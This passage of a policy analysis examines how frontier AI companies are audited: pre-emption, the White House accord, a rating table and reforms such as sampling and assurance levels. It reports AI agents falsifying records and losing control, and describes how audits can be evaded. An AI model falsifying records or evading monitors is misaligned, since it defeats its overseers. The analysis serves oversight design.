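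The bill would clearly block Illinois's audit requirement. The word "new" could arguably protect existing laws, but the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it doesn't. States could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so a similar case would probably survive.

The industry has wanted a federal law that pre-empts state AI laws for some time, but Congress has not passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group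 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues for a consistent national standard because companies may otherwise face conflicting state requirements and definitions, which burden smaller firms most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The worry about conflicting rules is reasonable, but the point about smaller firms matters little for audits, since the federal audit would apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

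The CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the association's economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. So about 94% of the estimated saving depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow AI down. The estimate is almost no help in judging the effect of one annual audit of a handful of companies.

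The opponents want different things. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of issues such as children's online safety. Butler would let Congress match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter" when the sponsors circulated a draft in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

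Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia was still objecting to the three-year provision in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is stronger against the bill as introduced, which has no time limit.

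On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the approach. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

A federal floor would be better for audits, because states could keep trying ideas Congress has not thought of, such as choosing the auditor themselves. But someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill, so the Illinois law is clearly stronger for that company. For OpenAI, the federal bill would add continuous assessment, which Illinois doesn't require. Courts might have to compare the laws clause by clause, and the industry would not get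 the single set of rules it wants.

### Prospects in the new Congress

H.R. 9925 had six sponsors by September, three from each party, and its only recorded step after introduction was referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that there was essentially no chance left of action before the November elections. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

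Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This should help a bill that requires audits. But President Trump can veto it, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel that might take over part of their jurisdiction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

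For now the federal government has only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September. The companies pledged to maintain internal controls, have a board committee oversee them, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Letting the companies choose an evaluator instead of an auditor is lenient, because running a few tests on a model is much less work than an audit.

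No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company can choose its own auditor and agree on the terms in private, so the accord does not guarantee the auditor's independence or set a measurable target.

The accord might still have some unintended legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission could accuse a company that falsely claims to have an independent auditor of deceiving consumers, but it couldn't bring that claim against a company merely for failing an audit.

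## Shared gaps and the reforms that would close them

Most outsiders who examine frontier AI companies still do so on the companies' terms. The table below rates eleven arrangements and laws on the five conditions. The ratings in the last three rows are based only on the legal texts, because the European Commission has not visibly used its powers, Illinois audits don't start until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

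| | Sanctions | Disclosure | Independence | Unannounced access | Measurable targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Not met: it can only advise | Partly met: detailed cyber reports, but no list of refusals | Partly met: developers choose what it gets | Not met: developers hand over the model | Not met: no score stops a release |
| US centre, American models | Not met: developers may ignore the results | Not met: no full report since o1 | Partly met: developers choose what to submit | Not met: developers hand over the model | Not met: no published pass mark |
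| US centre, Chinese open-weight models | Partly met: buyers may go elsewhere | Met: detailed public reports | Met: the developer controls nothing | Partly met: any day, but only after release | Not met: scores without a threshold |
| Short private reviews before release | Not met: the developer can carry on | Partly met: the developer can remove material | Partly met: the developer sets time and access | Not met: the developer sets the date | Partly met: thresholds in words |
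| OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra | Partly met: OpenAI limited itself | Partly met: outside results came late or incomplete | Not met: OpenAI judged its own model | Not met: OpenAI set the dates | Partly met: "Critical" is open to argument |
| Hugging Face investigation | Partly met: a lawsuit, but no automatic penalty | Met, for the agreed questions | Partly met: OpenAI set the scope | Not met: OpenAI supplied the records | Not met: questions without a standard |
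| METR inside Anthropic | Partly met: Anthropic decides what follows | Partly met: public conclusions, redacted evidence | Partly met: Anthropic sets the limits | Partly met: standing access to many systems | Partly met: "dramatic acceleration" needs judgement |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Partly met: findings reach a board committee | Partly met: nothing on internal-only models from Transluce | Partly met: OpenAI controls access | Partly met: weeks on site with selected material | Partly met: written claims, no pass mark |
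| EU AI Act | Met: fines and recalls | Partly met: summaries at most | Met: the Commission picks the experts | Partly met: the Commission picks the time but gives notice | Partly met: developers define acceptable risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly met: penalties for breaches, not for weak promises | Partly met: the public sees part of the results | Partly met: the developer hires the auditor | Not met: the developer can prepare for a yearly audit | Partly met: the developer's own framework |
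| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification | Partly met: a bad report alone forces no fix | Partly met: a redacted report | Partly met: the developer hires the verifier | Partly met: a continuous right of access | Partly met: estimated benefits against estimated risks |

Only five of the 55 ratings are "met", and none of those is for unannounced access or measurable targets. The cases are more alike on independence than they look. In nearly every case, outsiders write their own conclusions but the developer controls some other part of the process.

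The cases differ most in enforcement power and public disclosure, which rarely go together. The EU has the strongest sanctions but publishes little. The Hugging Face investigators explained their methods in detail but could not penalize OpenAI. The US centre does best with models that anyone can already download.

Several ratings are debatable. Both government institutes get "not met" for sanctions because developers can ignore them, yet developers do fix some of the flaws the institutes find, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. If having to fix such flaws counts as a sanction, the rating rises to "partly met". The EU's "met" for sanctions will look generous if the Commission never fines anyone. The US centre is independent of Chinese developers, but not of an administration that wants American AI to lead. "Partly met" is also a broad category. METR at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI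 have identical ratings, although METR has much broader access.

### Compulsory tests and a power to delay

At present a developer can release a model while its testers are still worried. If developers had to submit their models for testing, a regulator could delay a release until it was satisfied with the results. The House of Commons committee recommended such a regulator for Britain. In a letter to US Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for binding safety standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits.

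Mandatory audits have some support in the industry. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named third-party auditing as an idea that both the large developers and safety advocates favour. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed compulsory outside reviews. But supporting an audit is easier for a company than supporting a regulator that can stop a launch because of the results.

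The most serious objection to giving a regulator the power to delay releases is that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe. The regulator might have to block models on thin evidence or approve nearly everything. It could avoid much of this problem by starting with grounds that are easier to prove than danger, such as a developer skipping a promised test, refusing access or failing to meet a standard set in advance.

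Delay has real drawbacks, especially if defenders need the model to find security flaws. AEF-1's usual minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, is more than a third of the 75 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, much of the outside test could overlap with the developer's own, and the regulator could let trusted defenders use the model in the meantime.

A rule that covered only public releases would also leave a large loophole, because developers could use their most capable models in-house without releasing them. OpenAI, for example, never planned to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. The letter to the Senate therefore asks for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

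Government purchasing could provide a weaker sanction sooner. Brundage and colleagues recommend that agencies require audits before they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. This would put little pressure on a developer that sells nothing to the government, or on one like Safe Superintelligence, which they say does not prioritize releasing products.

### Publication by default

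Developers can currently remove evidence from a report before anyone else sees it. If publication were the default, the report would come out on a fixed date, and the developer would have to justify each passage it wanted to withhold. A regulator would hold the complete version.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar but slightly less strict. The company's board and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a standard summary. The auditor would have to confirm that the summary was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

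The best argument against fuller publication comes from Sam McCandlish, who says METR's evidence could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to keep some details from rivals, but a poor reason to keep them from a regulator. thezvi points out that Anthropic even redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. An official deciding whether the pace of research was dangerous would want to read that analysis.

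A regulator's copy would bring its own risks. Hackers might steal it, and a government that sees AI as a national contest might pass on what it learned or use it to favour one company. Limiting the number of readers, and letting them see the most sensitive parts only on the developer's premises, would reduce these risks but not remove them, so the regulator should probably not collect details irrelevant to safety.

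### Assigned auditors, a common fund and back-checks

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes to stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. The proposal is based on TÜV, the German inspection system that began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period.

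Each large company would contribute an estimated $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several months costs roughly $1 million or more, so even a $10 million contribution could pay for up to ten. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

A more awkward problem is that Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund. Evaluators might then worry about all the companies at once instead of just one. The companies would have less influence if the law made contributions compulsory and a public body appointed the fund's managers. METR uses developers' free computing even for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so the fund should also pay for computing.

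It is less clear whether private auditors should do all of this work. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared audits in nine industries, including nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and the checks are expensive. The paper concludes that governments should be directly involved in the deepest tests of dangerous models, while private firms could handle ordinary tests and governance reviews under public supervision. The comparison is weak evidence that public bodies catch more problems, because it covered who does the auditing rather than which system works best.

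Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors with public oversight, because governments struggle to recruit experts and keep up with the technology. The UK's AI Security Institute is a counterexample. It reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while they estimate that METR has 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. This suggests that a government willing to pay can build a serious testing team, though other governments may find it hard to copy the UK.

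Someone should repeat some of the audits, whoever does them first. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board the United States created to oversee financial auditors after accounting scandals such as Enron's. This body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. It could also have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first.

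Frontier AI would need a higher rate of back-checks than Gujarat did. Suppose an evaluator does three audits a year. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. At 50% per audit, it rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. More back-checks would be hard to staff when evaluators are scarce, but a second team could recheck only the few most important findings.

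### Standing access and random samples

An assessment can be accurate about one model and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model, while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or some other setting after the audit.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together.
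- The public product is secure, but the stored model weights are easy to steal.

To catch such problems, an auditor needs continuing access to the systems a company uses internally and the right to take records from them without warning. Anthropic has partly met this need by giving METR access to many internal tools. It also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, UA.News reports.

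A random sample has to be large enough to contain the problem. If a share p of all transcripts shows some kind of misbehaviour, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one such transcript needs about this many:

sample size = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of transcripts with the problem | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 7%, the share with falsified records in the Hugging Face investigation | 42 |
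| 1% | 299 |
| 0.063%, GPT-6 Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | About 4,750 |

The 7% applies only to the transcripts that the investigators held. Falsified records would have been much rarer in a sample from all of OpenAI's agents. Misbehaviour also tends to cluster in a few days or projects, so auditors should combine random samples with closer checks where something already looks wrong. Sampling a falsified transcript helps only if the auditor notices the falsification.

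Developers' main objection is security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from outside access, including model theft, stolen passwords and accidental exposure. It also lists "access persistence", a direct problem for anyone who wants standing access. Google supported the project, and frontier developers took part in its workshops, but outside evaluators did too.

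The two aims are easier to reconcile if the audit organisation has a permanent right of access while each person's permission expires unless renewed. Staff can work on the company's devices and read records that they cannot copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend such time limits, and giving each evaluator only the access the task requires. Technical protection may eventually help too. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system that lets both sides protect their secrets during a test, but only on small models not used in products.

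### Pass marks fixed before the test

Evaluators who choose the scoring method after they see the results can reach almost any answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a scientific practice in which researchers record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. They also mention proposals for governments to set an acceptable level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to meet it.

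The protocol has to specify the number of attempts as well as the pass mark. For example, a regulator might want to hold back any model that completes a simulated attack 30% of the time, but not one that succeeds only 5% of the time.

| Rule | Chance that the 30% model passes | Chance that the 5% model fails |
|---|---|---|
| A model fails with 3 or more successes in 10 attempts | 38% | About 1% |
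| A model fails with 6 or more successes in 40 attempts | About 1% | About 1% |

Both rules are clear enough that two testers would apply them the same way, but the first would pass the dangerous model more than a third of the time.

Companies will aim at a fixed mark, improving the measure instead of the thing it was meant to track, a problem known as Goodhart's Law. A mark can also go out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want durable goals with methods that change as models do. A regulator could publish the rule, keep the test questions secret and revise both on a schedule. Evaluators would also need time for unplanned exploration, because a protocol written in advance can't cover a danger nobody has thought of. They should report these findings separately, so that a surprising result can prompt another test without changing the pass mark halfway through.

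### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how thoroughly an auditor investigated. Two reports may both conclude that a company's risk is low, even though one team spent three weeks with a model and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | What a reader can trust | What the reader still has to assume | What the audit requires |
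|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Standard tests and a look at some documents revealed no glaring problem in one system | The company's account of itself is mostly true | Weeks or a few months; several versions of the model; some internal documents; about $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | In the areas sampled, practice matches policy, and the auditor has repeated some of the company's tests | The sample is representative, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Months; some access to the model's internals; decision records; interviews across the company; about $1 million or more |
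| AAL-3, high | The auditor would catch most concealment and any major undisclosed training run | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; full access to models and decisions; pay from a source other than the company; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries hard to cheat | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Continuous checks down to the computer chips; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; several million dollars a year |

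The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-3 audit could establish very reliably that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs are rough estimates, described in the paper as highly uncertain.

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. METR's November assessment of Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, with eleven weeks of work, staff interviews and data on unreleased models.

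The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers continuous access, which resembles AAL-3. But the developer would hire the verifiers, so their audits would not meet AAL-3's requirement that funding come from someone other than the developer.

The proposal calls for many more audits, and staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other likely auditors helped write it. This conflict of interest doesn't make the levels wrong, but someone outside the field should help decide how much auditing each developer needs.

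### Why the reforms depend on one another

A law that required every developer to submit its models for testing could change very little if it set no pass mark. Developers would meet their obligation by handing over the model, whatever the result. A regulator that tried to delay a release would have to devise a standard for that case, and the company's lawyers would surely object that none had existed beforehand.

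Publishing the results does not help if the auditor depends on the company. If the audits in Gujarat had been published, residents would have read that nearly all plants met the limit for airborne particles, when most did not. Publishing a false report may be worse than keeping it private, because more people rely on it.

Fines without access also fail, because a regulator can't punish what it never learns about. If California is right, OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the times it lost control of its agents, and a higher fine would not have helped a regulator find the rest.

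Back-checks need fixed protocols too, because a gap between two teams' results says little about honesty if they used different methods.

Governments could start before all five reforms are perfect. They could first check promises that are already easy to verify, such as a developer's promise to run a particular test, secure its models or pause work when its policy requires it. A public body would assign the auditor, who could inspect the relevant records without notice. The regulator would get the full report and could fine the company for a breach. Such a scheme would meet all five conditions for a narrow set of questions, and governments could add tests of dangerous abilities as the science improved. They would also need to set minimum requirements for the promises, since a developer could otherwise protect itself by promising less.

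### What the reforms would cost

Skilled people are probably scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had six embedded evaluators, as Anthropic does, they would need 36 people in total, which seems manageable.

But six people may be far too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. At 50 evaluators per company, the six companies would need 300, which could be nearly the whole field. Stein and colleagues likewise think public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the EU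 or the US might need hundreds of staff.

Frequent audits would make the shortage worse. The federal bill's first June draft would have required two audits a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If audits became compulsory too quickly, developers might have to hire whoever was available, and auditors might rush the work.

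Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, to do part of the work. AI agents could read more records, but they cannot yet replace experienced people. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", or very hard to understand, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

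Auditors may also want protection from lawsuits before they examine the most dangerous systems, but Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm within the audit's scope.

False reassurance may be the hardest harm to notice. Financial auditors have long struggled with the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud, though their task is narrower. Krell says security auditors who reach only part of a large system produce some real findings, while the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". An AI company could similarly advertise a three-week test as proof that its model is safe, and customers might then take fewer precautions than they would have with no audit.

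Stating the assurance level on every report would help only readers who know what the levels mean, while an expiry rule would help other readers too. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Evaluators have not agreed on which changes are material. If every small update cancelled the certificate, customers would soon ignore cancellations, but if only a new model did, a company could switch off an important filter and stay certified.
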